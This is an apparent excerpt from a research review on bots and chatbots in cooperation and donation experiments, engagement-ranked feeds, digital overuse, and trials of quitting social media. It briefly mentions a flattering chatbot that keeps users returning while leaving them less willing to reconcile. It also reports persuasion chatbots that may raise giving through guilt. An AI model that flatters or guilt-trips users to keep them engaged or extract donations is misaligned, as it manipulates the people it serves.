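A person can decide alone to donate or apologise, but cooperation is harder to sustain because each person's effort is worthwhile only if others contribute too. Researchers study this with public goods games, in which contributing leaves the individual worse off but benefits the group. People typically contribute at first, then stop as they see others taking advantage of them.

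Before modern chatbots, *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) tested whether simple bots could prevent this decline. The study put 1,024 people in groups of 16 and linked each person to about five neighbours. In each of 30 rounds, people could either keep their money or pay 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents. They could also occasionally make or break links.

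In some groups, the researchers added bots that always cooperated and offered people extra chances to change their links. The bots differed in which changes they offered.

| Bots in the group | Share cooperating at the start | Share cooperating at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Offered random changes of link | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Offered new links to cooperators | 69.9% | 31.7% |
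| Offered to cut links to people who kept their money | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Cooperation clearly rose only when the bots offered people the chance to cut links with those who kept their money. This worked even when people knew that the offers came from bots. Cooperation declined much as usual when the bots always cooperated without offering changes to links, and when they copied each person's last move. Offering new links to cooperators also failed, because it gave people who kept their money more cooperators to exploit.

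The bots succeeded by changing who benefited from whose cooperation. Someone with five cooperative neighbours receives 50 cents a round and pays 25 cents to cooperate, for a gain of 25 cents. Someone who keeps their money but has only one cooperative neighbour left gains 10 cents. In the groups whose bots offered to cut off non-cooperators, cooperators clustered together and gradually came to earn more than the others, although the method relied on excluding people. There were only eight groups for each type of bot, and the players were strangers online.

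### Language models as partners and facilitators

Later studies have used chatbots that can hold a conversation, but mostly as partners in a game. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which 234 people played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players do well if both cooperate, but each can do better in any one round by betraying the other. People playing against GPT-5.2 cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat and in 84% when they could chat with it before each game. Chatting before every round raised this only to 85%. The model nearly always began by cooperating and rarely betrayed anyone first, so there was seldom a breakdown in cooperation to discuss.

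This shows that people will cooperate with a reliable chatbot, which also earns them more money, but not that they treat other people better afterwards. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, tested whether they do, using simple bots and 4,171 people. Participants played ten rounds with a programmed partner that the researchers described as either a bot or a human, then played with a new partner who really was human.

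In the first of two experiments, people who thought they had played with a bot had about half the odds of cooperating with a new partner. The odds of later cooperation were about three times as high when the first partner had cooperated at first and then copied the participant's moves as when it had acted at random. A bot that reciprocates both cooperation and betrayal may therefore encourage later cooperation, though believing that the partner is a bot seems to weaken it. Both members of each new pair in this experiment had previously had the same kind of partner, which could have magnified the differences.

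Labelling a partner as an AI does not always change how much people cooperate. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports a public goods game in which groups contributed nearly the same amounts whether the researchers labelled one member as human or as AI. Cooperation rates were also similar in both conditions in a separate one-shot prisoner's dilemma. None of these games tested a chatbot that tries to improve relations between other people.

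In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to divide a real charity budget, totalling $7,200, after five-minute discussions. In some discussions, a language model acted as facilitator, summarising views or stepping in when the conversation went off track. The groups agreed no more closely with a facilitator than without one, yet people preferred having it. They also said it made the discussion more inclusive, although the transcripts showed no fairer division of speaking time. In an exploratory analysis, the facilitators also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. The total budget was fixed, so the study could not show whether a facilitator makes people more generous, and five minutes is very little time to settle a disagreement.

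### Did helping become more rewarding?

None of the conversation experiments shows that people found helping more rewarding. In the study by Hackenburg's team, people said they enjoyed talking with the AI more than with the canvassers, but this is different from enjoying the donation. If giving had become more rewarding, people might have given more at the next opportunity. They did not do so at the follow-up, although one gift of a few pence may be too small to change later choices.

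The AI's strategy could still plausibly make giving more satisfying. In research that Lara Aknin, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues published in 2013, people who gave more to a charity felt happier when its appeal explained that the money would provide mosquito nets, but not when the appeal was more general. An AI could explain what a donation would do beforehand and later report what it had achieved. The report might reward the donor, though none of these experiments tested one.

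People may also give more while feeling worse. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people each talked for three minutes to one of eight chatbots that asked for donations to a fictional wildlife charity, then said how much of an imaginary €10 they would give. Those who talked to a pessimistic chatbot reported a clearly worse mood than those who talked to an optimistic one, and trusted the chatbot less. They offered slightly more, but the difference was very small and only borderline significant. People in a better mood tended to offer more, so if the pessimistic chatbots did raise giving, they probably did it in some other way, such as through guilt or a sense of urgency.

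Shirado and Christakis's study of simple bots provides the best evidence that cooperation became more rewarding, because cooperators ended up earning more than people who kept their money. But that reward was financial and depended on how the bots had rearranged the group. The study did not test whether people enjoyed cooperating more, or whether they kept cooperating in a new group without bots.

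## Why do products built to hold attention depart from what users want?

A flattering chatbot can bring users back while leaving them less willing to make up after a quarrel. Social feeds and video services can cause a similar problem on a much larger scale. Their algorithms show people what they are likely to click on, watch or come back for, which is not always what they would choose if they stopped to think.

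### How a feed decides what comes first

Most feeds make money from advertising, so the company earns more when people look at more posts. Users seem to mind the adverts surprisingly little. In an experiment with 1,810 Facebook users, hiding 82% of the adverts raised time on the platform by only 6% (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026, *Social media advertising loads as prices*).

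When someone opens a social media app, its algorithm predicts how likely that person is to respond to each post in a pool. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of response, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). A typical system scores each post by multiplying each prediction by a weight and adding up the results, then puts the post with the highest score first.

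Suppose a feed gives 1 point for a click and 10 for a comment, and has two posts to rank for a user. One is a video of strangers shouting in a car park, with a 12% chance of a click and a 3% chance of a comment. Its score is 0.12 × 1 + 0.03 × 10 = 0.42. The other is a friend's account of her first month in a new job, with chances of 6% and 1%, which scores 0.16, so the feed shows the video first. If the company asked similar users the next day, 30% might say the video had been worth seeing, and 70% might say so of the friend's post. But the company doesn't ask, and the score includes no measure of whether a post was worth seeing.

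The predictions in this example are accurate, since people do click on the video more. The mistake is treating a click as evidence of what someone wants. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference, and it works well for many purchases.

### Impulsive and reflective wants

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it. That would have been fine with a bowl of salad, but some of the guests were hoping the chips would go away.

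Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model in which each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. The reflective side decides whether to open the app and wants to see a certain number of items. The impulsive side reacts only to the item on the screen. If that item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. They call the chance of this happening the content's "moreishness".

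Let q be the chance, after each item, that the user's reflective side still wants another, and let p be the moreishness. On average, the user wants 1/(1 − q) items and then watches another p/(1 − p) on impulse. If each wanted item is worth v and the time spent on any item would be worth W elsewhere, the average net benefit of a visit is (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p). The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

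| Content | Items wanted | Extra items on impulse | Total watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish (p = 0.5) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish (p = 0.8) | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish still (p = 0.83) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| More interesting (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows have the same session length, but one user gained 10 and the other gained nothing. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell these users apart. If moreishness rises further, the user's reflective side expects a wasted evening, and the user stops opening the app. The company then sees the user quit suddenly after sessions that had been getting steadily longer.

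The platform in this model is trying to make its users happy, so the problem doesn't depend on greed. It could also affect a well-meant health app, such as the diabetes programme Sweetch, whose algorithm learned which notifications drew engagement. The problem doesn't always involve impulse. A ten-part video course can hold people longer than one short video that answers their question, and be worth less to them. But moreish content can also be good, as with a gripping novel, so minimising moreishness would not be the right goal either.

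All this is theory, and it rests on the debatable assumption that what people want on reflection is what they really want. People may look back on an evening of silly videos with more guilt than it deserves. The model also assumes that users know how long they will get stuck, which is only roughly true.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli's team tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Users then read both sets in mixed order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

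They rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Reading them made people angrier, but also a little happier.

These differences in what people wanted are small, and overall users preferred the algorithm's feed. But a system with so much data about each user should easily beat "newest first". Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological feed, yet users' answers showed hardly any preference for it. Those answers may be imperfect, since some people might not like to admit that they enjoy a political fight. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

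### How much of their use would people cut?

Letting people restrict their own use of an app is a more direct way to find out whether they use it too much by their own standards. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran an experiment of this kind in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. It covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which is more than "social media" usually means.

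Some participants got a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, which most of them could not immediately override. They had no financial reason to use it, but 78% set limits that constrained them and kept those limits until the end of the study. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. These results are hard to explain if participants were already using their phones exactly as much as they wanted.

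To test for habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their daily use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during the payments. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments ended and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, because using the apps less had made them somewhat less tempting.

From these results, Allcott's team estimated that people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, or 31%, if they had no self-control problems. This is more than double the 22 minutes because each day's overuse makes the next day's more likely, so the effect of removing it would grow. The larger figure depends on a model of how habits build up and fade. The team also assumed that the limits had removed self-control problems completely. If they had not, the estimate would be too low.

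The excess varies widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports an estimated excess of under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. Participants in the control group also repeatedly underestimated their future use, by about 4%, even after a reminder of how much they had used the apps recently.

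The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos had spread to most platforms, and its volunteers were not typical of American adults. It also cannot show how much of the overuse comes from design. People say they eat too much unhealthy food and watch too much television, and some would probably overuse a feed that was not designed to hold their attention.

### Staying because everyone else does

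Someone with perfect self-control may still use a platform they wish did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) studied this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much each student would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked how much each would pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students at their university to give it up together.

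*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports in its final figures that the average TikTok user needed $55 to leave the platform on their own but would have paid $24 for everyone on campus to leave. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $6. The average user would therefore be best off if nobody used TikTok and worst off if they alone left, so using it is the sensible choice for each student while others do. Among users who wanted a shutdown, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out.

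A general dislike of technology doesn't seem to explain the result, because only 5% of students said they would prefer a world without navigation apps. The share of users caught in the trap is less certain. Measured by willingness to pay, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have been better off without the platform. When asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without it, which reverses the order of the two platforms. Students are also unusually dependent on one shared social circle, and the joint shutdown would go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up.

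In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) later found similar evidence. People valued other social apps much more if a ban removed everyone from TikTok than if they alone left it. People therefore stay on a platform partly because others are there, and better ranking or stronger willpower would not change that.

### Infinite scroll and autoplay

Infinite scroll loads new posts before the reader reaches the bottom of the page. This removes a natural moment to reflect on whether to continue, and *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024) links the low effort of scrolling to endless sessions. Researchers outside the companies cannot easily redesign a live app, so they often test interruptions instead. *Scrolling in the Deep* (Meinhardt, Rietzler and colleagues, 2025), which followed 72 users for a week, notes that such interruptions work at first but that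 people become used to them. People easily ignore weak interruptions and abandon strong ones out of annoyance, so *Can't Stop* (2026) explores interruptions that grow harder to ignore the longer someone scrolls.

This research suggests that interruptions can reduce scrolling, but it doesn't show how many minutes infinite scroll adds. An on-screen warning gives people a place to stop, as the bottom of a page would, but it also tells them that they may be overdoing it.

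The evidence on autoplay is more direct. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned half of 76 regular American viewers to turn autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. The group assigned to turn it off watched 21 minutes less a day than the others, and their sessions were about 17 minutes shorter. They also took about 24 seconds longer between programmes, which fits the idea that a pause gives people time to decide.

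Participants had averaged only about 50 minutes a day beforehand, so 21 minutes is a very large effect for a five-second countdown. Some of it may be luck, because the trial was so small. Participants also knew they had changed the setting, which may have made them pay more attention to their viewing. Both groups watched more than usual during the study, but the increase was smaller in the group without autoplay.

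Watching less did not necessarily leave participants better off. Allcott and colleagues suggest calling a feature addictive if users would choose in advance to do without it, and engaging if they would keep it. By that test, autoplay is a mixed case. Before the trial, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, but 62% disagreed with the statement that they liked programmes to start automatically. They all had autoplay on, because it is the default and the researchers had excluded anyone who had ever turned it off. At the end of the trial, participants were divided on whether autoplay's convenience outweighed its drawbacks.

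### Notifications and the slot-machine comparison

Notifications bring people back to apps they have closed. In a two-week experiment that Nicholas Fitz, Kostadin Kushlev and colleagues published in 2019, people who received their notifications in three daily batches felt more attentive and more in control of their phones than those who received them as usual. People who received none gained little and felt more anxious about missing something. Users therefore seem to want some notifications but fewer interruptions. The results don't show how much extra use the usual notifications cause.

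In a widely read 2016 essay, Tristan Harris made the popular claim that a phone is a slot machine because its rewards are unpredictable. He compared pulling down to refresh a feed with pulling the machine's lever. The idea comes from animal experiments by Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner, who found in the 1950s that pigeons rewarded after an unpredictable number of pecks pecked fast and continued for a long time after the food stopped.

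There is good evidence that social rewards affect what people do online. In 2021, Björn Lindström and colleagues analysed over a million posts and found that people posted again sooner when likes were coming in at a higher average rate. But this finding is about the amount of reward, whereas the slot-machine claim is about its unpredictability. To test that claim, researchers would have to give two groups equally good posts, or the same number of likes on average, but deliver them less predictably to one group. No one seems to have published such an experiment on a major feed.

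Posts also vary in quality without anyone designing them to, as emails do. Allcott and colleagues make a narrower comparison with gambling apps, which, like feeds, are available at all hours and which companies refine through constant experiments. That comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that feeds are as hard to give up. The American manual of psychiatric diagnoses recognises gambling disorder but not social media addiction. And while scrolling takes up users' time, it doesn't put their rent money at risk.

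### Value, retention and surveys

The best defence of engagement is that people mostly use things because they like them. If self-control problems account for 31% of use, something else explains the other 69%. About 42% of participants in the digital addiction experiment did not want to change how much they used their phones. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs Americans about $20 billion a year, whereas estimates of a single platform's value to its users run from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. However, most of these estimates of value assume that everyone else stays on the platform, so part of the benefit they measure may be only that users avoid missing out.

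Companies also have their own reasons to look beyond the next click. Users who regret every visit may eventually leave, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching for changes that lengthen sessions while fewer people open the app. In 2022, Facebook's analytics team described an experiment in which sending fewer notifications reduced use at first, but use recovered over about a year and ended higher than before. A company that judged the change after two weeks would have cancelled it. Facebook was reporting its own success, however, and may have had failures it did not publish. Retention is also an imperfect guide to what users want, because people caught in a habit or a collective trap keep coming back too.

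Surveys measure satisfaction more directly. In the example of the two posts, suppose the company also trains a model to predict whether a user would call a post worth seeing, and gives a "yes" 1 point. If the predicted probability is 0.30 for the video and 0.70 for the friend's post, the video's score rises to 0.42 + 0.30 = 0.72, and the friend's post rises to 0.16 + 0.70 = 0.86 and goes first. YouTube has used a version of this method. Cristos Goodrow, one of its engineering executives, wrote in 2021 that it asked some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counted only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime", and trained a model to predict everyone else's ratings. The effect on a feed depends on how much weight the company gives these predictions. Survey answers are also far scarcer than clicks.

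What people say they want on reflection is also biased. Milli's team re-ranked about twenty tweets for each person by what that person had said they wanted to see. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the reader's side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. But half of the twenty tweets had come from the engagement algorithm, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose from.

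## Does technology built to hold attention harm wellbeing?

People can use an app more than they would like without being unhappier for it. An evening of silly videos may waste time but do no other harm, and whatever it replaced may have been no better. To test whether apps affect wellbeing, researchers have taken them away from randomly chosen people and compared their wellbeing with that of people who kept them. Nearly all of these experiments were on adults, although most of the public debate is about teenagers.

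### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

In 2018 Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow paid American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the midterm elections. Their 2020 paper compares this group with users who carried on as normal, about 1,600 people in all. Those who deactivated gained about an hour a day. They said they spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, and less time online. On an index that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, they scored 0.09 standard deviations better than the control group.

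In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) report a trial about 20 times as large. They ran it with employees of Meta, which owns both platforms, and recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. A randomly chosen 27% could earn $150 by staying off the platform for six weeks, and the rest could earn $25 by staying off it for only the first week. After the election, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

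Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is less certain, because it misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the 61 outcomes the team tested. Both effects are small. A gain of 0.06 would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average, more than four times the Facebook effect.

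About a quarter of the participants let the researchers track their phone use. People who left Facebook spent 37 minutes less a day on it but only 9 minutes less on apps overall. People who left Instagram saved 20 minutes a day and spent all of it on other apps. The Instagram trial therefore compared Instagram with alternatives such as TikTok, YouTube and web browsing, and gives little evidence about the effect of using a phone less.

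Meta invited 10.6 million people to the Facebook trial, and fewer than one in 500 took part. All of them were willing to leave for $25 a week, so the trial probably excluded people who would have missed Facebook badly, and the average user might gain less from leaving. The election may also have made both platforms more stressful than usual, although politically active people did not clearly gain more from leaving.

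### Blocking the internet on a phone

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, tested a much broader restriction. They asked 467 iPhone owners in the United States and Canada to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer or tablet. About half started immediately, and the rest served as controls for two weeks before starting their own block.

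In the group that began at once, phone use fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. People reported spending more time socialising in person, exercising, being outdoors and doing hobbies, less time watching and reading media, and slightly more time sleeping. Their wellbeing and mental health improved, as did their scores on an attention test in which they had to press a key for pictures of cities but not for mountains.

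Castelo's team reports gains in this group of 0.46 standard deviations for wellbeing and 0.57 for mental health, and says the effect on depression is larger than that of antidepressants. These figures are not comparable with the Facebook ones because the team divided each gain by the spread of people's changes, which was narrower than the spread of their scores. Dividing by the spread of scores instead, and subtracting the small change among the controls, gives roughly 0.27 for wellbeing and 0.39 for mental health. The comparison with antidepressants is also flawed because drug trials subtract the improvement people show on a placebo, and this trial had no placebo.

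Even the lower figures are several times the effect of leaving Facebook. One likely reason is that the block removed two and a half hours of phone use a day, whereas people who left Facebook or Instagram mostly moved to other apps. But participants knew that the study was about smartphones and wellbeing, and 83% were keen to use theirs less, so many of them must have expected to feel better. A third dropped out, and they had started with worse mental health than those who stayed. Expectations are less of a worry for the attention test, though people who think they should be improving may try harder.

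Castelo and colleagues also report that 91% of people improved on at least one of the three outcomes, but many of the controls also improved while their phones were working normally. During the first two weeks, 47% of the controls improved in wellbeing, 52% in mental health and 46% in attention. If improvements in the three outcomes were unrelated, 86% of the controls would have improved on at least one.

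Only about a quarter of participants kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days. Partial use seems to have helped too, since the averages above include people who switched it off. Two weeks after the first group got the internet back, their phone use had risen to 265 minutes a day, which was still below where it started. Their wellbeing had not fully returned to its starting level either.

### Why the reviews of smaller trials disagree

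Asking people to cut down achieves much less. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes four studies by Andrea Howard and her students at Carleton University. In the first three, they asked young adults who averaged nearly three hours of social media a day to limit it to about 30 minutes a day for three weeks. Of the 346 who later supplied data, only 10% managed it for even one week. In the fourth study, the limit was an hour, with daily reminders, and more than half never met it. Wellbeing did not improve in any of the studies. These results show that asking doesn't work on people who aren't especially motivated, but they don't show what would have happened if people had complied.

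Researchers have combined the results of dozens of similar trials and reached conflicting conclusions. Christopher Ferguson's 2024 meta-analysis of 27 experiments found an average effect no different from zero. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, objected that he had ignored how long the breaks lasted. A critic's blog post, Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*, splits Ferguson's figures by length: −0.18 standard deviations for breaks of a day, 0.02 for a week and 0.20 for several weeks. This pattern makes sense if people spend the first day or two mostly missing the app, but critics can also find such patterns by chance when they divide up results they have already seen.

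According to PsyPost, however, a separate review, *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025), found that giving up social media had no significant effect on positive mood, negative mood or life satisfaction, whether people stopped for a day or for nearly a month.

Reviews that also include partial limits, and that look at symptoms, are more favourable. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten trials with 1,491 people and found that depression symptoms improved by 0.25 standard deviations after adjusting for publication bias. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 35 studies and 7,160 people, found improvements of 0.22 for depression, 0.19 for anxiety and 0.36 for wellbeing, although the wellbeing figure could plausibly range from 0.10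 to 0.63. Giving up completely may also deprive people of something they need. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial in which people who cut their phone use by an hour a day for a week had larger and more stable benefits four months later than people who had stopped altogether.

The 35 studies cannot include the 2020 election trial, which was over four times as large as all of them together and whose controls also had to leave for a week. The result of a trial that much larger deserves more weight than the average of the others. Allcott and colleagues calculate that seven earlier experiments with breaks of at least a week averaged 0.11, nearly double their own Facebook estimate. Small studies also exaggerated the effects of nudges, and publication bias may have inflated the results here too. Expectations may also have contributed, because people know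 when they have lost an app. In the election trial, everyone had agreed to leave and did so for a while, which should have made the two groups' expectations more alike.

The 2026 meta-analysis also estimates that a short-term worldwide reduction in social media use could relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. This assumes that results from student volunteers over one to three weeks would hold for all users, and there is little reason to believe they would.

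### When Facebook came to campus

A person who quits Facebook on their own still has friends who organise their social lives on it. If a platform harms people by changing how everyone around them behaves, studies that remove individual users will miss most of the harm.

Facebook's spread through American colleges in stages, starting at Harvard in February 2004, created a natural experiment on whole communities. In a 2022 paper, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes over the same period at colleges still waiting for it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, a change about 40% larger than the improvement from leaving Facebook in 2020. The effect was larger among students the researchers expected to compare themselves unfavourably with their peers.

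The method relies on the assumption that mental health would otherwise have followed the same path at colleges that got Facebook early and those that got it late. If so, the result is evidence against blaming the harm on addictive design alone. Facebook had no news feed then, so it had no ranking algorithm or endless scroll. Students could mostly just look at one another's profiles, and that seems to have been enough to make some of them feel worse.

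### Potatoes, glasses and 0.4%

Far more studies ask people about their technology use and their mood and look for an association. The result depends on many choices, such as which questions count as measuring wellbeing, which devices to include and what to adjust for. A specification curve analysis runs every defensible combination of these choices and reports the full range of results, so that researchers can't report only the one they prefer.

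Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski used this method in 2019 to analyse three surveys covering a total of more than 350,000 British and American teenagers. Digital technology use was associated with slightly lower wellbeing, but explained at most 0.4% of the variation. Regularly eating potatoes was almost as negatively associated with wellbeing, and wearing glasses was more so.

An association that explains 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing is larger than it sounds. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. If we split teenagers into a lighter-using half and a heavier-using half, the heavier users would be about 0.1 standard deviations worse off on average, which is close to the effects in the Facebook trials. That difference is small for any one person but could matter across a population, if technology is the cause.

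Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, the psychologists most associated with the case against smartphones, objected that the analysis combined boys with girls, and social media with television and games. Associations are stronger for girls who use social media heavily. After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, by Haidt and Zach Rausch, cites a study of one of the same British surveys in which heavy users were three times as likely to be depressed as light users. Both findings can be true because the 0.4% describes everyone and the heaviest users are a minority.

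The surveys also depend on people's own estimates of their use, which are often inaccurate. In a 2021 meta-analysis by Douglas Parry and colleagues, estimates correlated at only 0.38 with device records. If the errors were random, a correlation of 0.06 in the surveys would imply a true one of about 0.17. But if unhappy people overestimate their use more than others do, the errors are not random and the surveys exaggerate the association.

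Better measurement would not make correlational studies reliable evidence of cause. Allcott and colleagues applied standard correlational methods to their own data and compared the results with those of their experiment. The correlational results were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes suggested harm where the experiment found benefit, or the reverse.

### Who is affected most?

An average effect near zero can hide a large effect on a few people. If leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of one user in ten by 0.4 standard deviations and did nothing for the rest, the average improvement would be 0.04, almost exactly what the election trial found.

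In that trial, leaving Instagram improved wellbeing by 0.111 standard deviations among women aged 18 to 24, more than twice the gain in any other group. This fits the common worry about young women and appearance, but the researchers had not planned the comparison, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. For Facebook, the gains were larger among people over 35.

The evidence is mixed on whether people who are already unhappy, or who use social media most, benefit more from cutting back. The After Babel article cites a trial by Christopher Davis and Gary Goldfield with 220 distressed young people, in which those who limited their use to about an hour a day for three weeks became less depressed and anxious. In the 2026 meta-analysis, anxiety improved more in studies of heavier users. But *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem* reports no significant gain in wellbeing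 or sleep when students who used social media heavily cut back. The election trial, which was much better able to detect such differences, found no clear sign that heavy users or people in a worse emotional state gained more. Social media probably harms some people badly, but researchers can't yet reliably identify them.

### Did social media cause the decline in teenagers' mental health?

Haidt and Twenge argue that smartphones and social media are a major cause of a decline in teenagers' mental health since about 2010. Their argument has several steps, and some are much better supported than others. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, is one of their best-known critics.

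**Teenagers' mental health has worsened.** In a large American government survey, the share of 12- to 17-year-olds who had experienced major depression in the past year rose from about 8% in 2011 to 20% in 2021. These figures come from teenagers' own answers, so they would not be affected by the extra screening and new coding rules that sceptics say explain some of the rise in hospital diagnoses. Teenagers may have become more willing to report symptoms, though probably not by enough to explain a rise of this size. The trend varies a good deal between countries.

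**The timing roughly fits.** The American decline began as smartphones and Instagram were spreading among teenagers. Odgers replies that America had other problems at the time, including economic hardship, violence and the opioid epidemic. Haidt answers that American troubles cannot explain similar declines in Britain, Canada and Australia. He has a point, but the suicide rate among young Americans began to climb around 2007, when hardly any teenagers had a smartphone.

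Heavy social media users are more depressed, but their use may not be the cause. Odgers argues that depression often comes first and leads teenagers to use social media more. Studies that follow the same people over time suggest that the effect goes both ways. In 2022 Orben, Przybylski and colleagues used data on more than 17,000 British people aged 10 to 21, some of whom had answered the survey every year. Higher social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later among girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15, and again at 19. Lower life satisfaction also predicted more social media use a year later. These links were small, and something unmeasured, such as trouble at home, could cause both the higher use and the lower satisfaction.

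**Experiments show that cutting social media use helps adults a little, but there is hardly any evidence for younger teenagers.** *The effects of social media restriction* (2025), a review of 32 articles, found only studies of college students and adults, with an average age of 23. EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs* describes a recent trial in teenagers, in which an overnight curfew was the easiest rule for families to keep and improved sleep most consistently. Better sleep is a more modest result than a cure for depression, but it matters to teenagers, and a curfew leaves their social lives mostly intact.

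The rest of the case depends heavily on the claim that the harm to a whole generation is larger than the harm to one user. The distress scores of Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. Allcott and colleagues calculate that the effect of leaving Instagram on people of that age is about 17% as large. Haidt argues that such trials miss most of the damage, because a teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends who are still online, whereas a generation that never moved online would have kept meeting in person. The college students who would pay for everyone on campus to leave TikTok seem to agree with him. Facebook's arrival at colleges did affect whole communities, but its effect was also under 0.1 standard deviations. That result covers a short period and a far simpler product, so today's platforms could have a much larger effect, though this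 is unproven. Orben is helping to lead a trial in schools in Bradford, England, designed to test this by limiting social media for whole year groups together.

Odgers and Haidt agree on more remedies than their exchanges suggest, including stricter content moderation. They disagree about age limits, which Odgers expects to be ineffective and thinks could backfire.

### Australia's under-16 ban

Since December 2025, Australian law has required the major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s holding accounts, partly in an attempt to remove a whole age group at once. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes one of the first evaluations, in which the University of Newcastle in Australia surveyed 408 people aged 12 to 17 before the law took effect and three months afterwards.

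More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. Many kept their own accounts. Depending on the platform, 9% to 29% used somebody else's, and 15% to 19% used a fake one. About two-thirds had met an age check, but often they only had to state their age. Daily use did not change among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds. It rose among those over 16, whom the law does not cover, so the ban may have reduced use by more than the small fall suggests.

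Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reported at the end of July that little had changed. Nearly 22% of children were on Pinterest, which the ban exempts, and their use of AI chatbots showed no statistically significant change.

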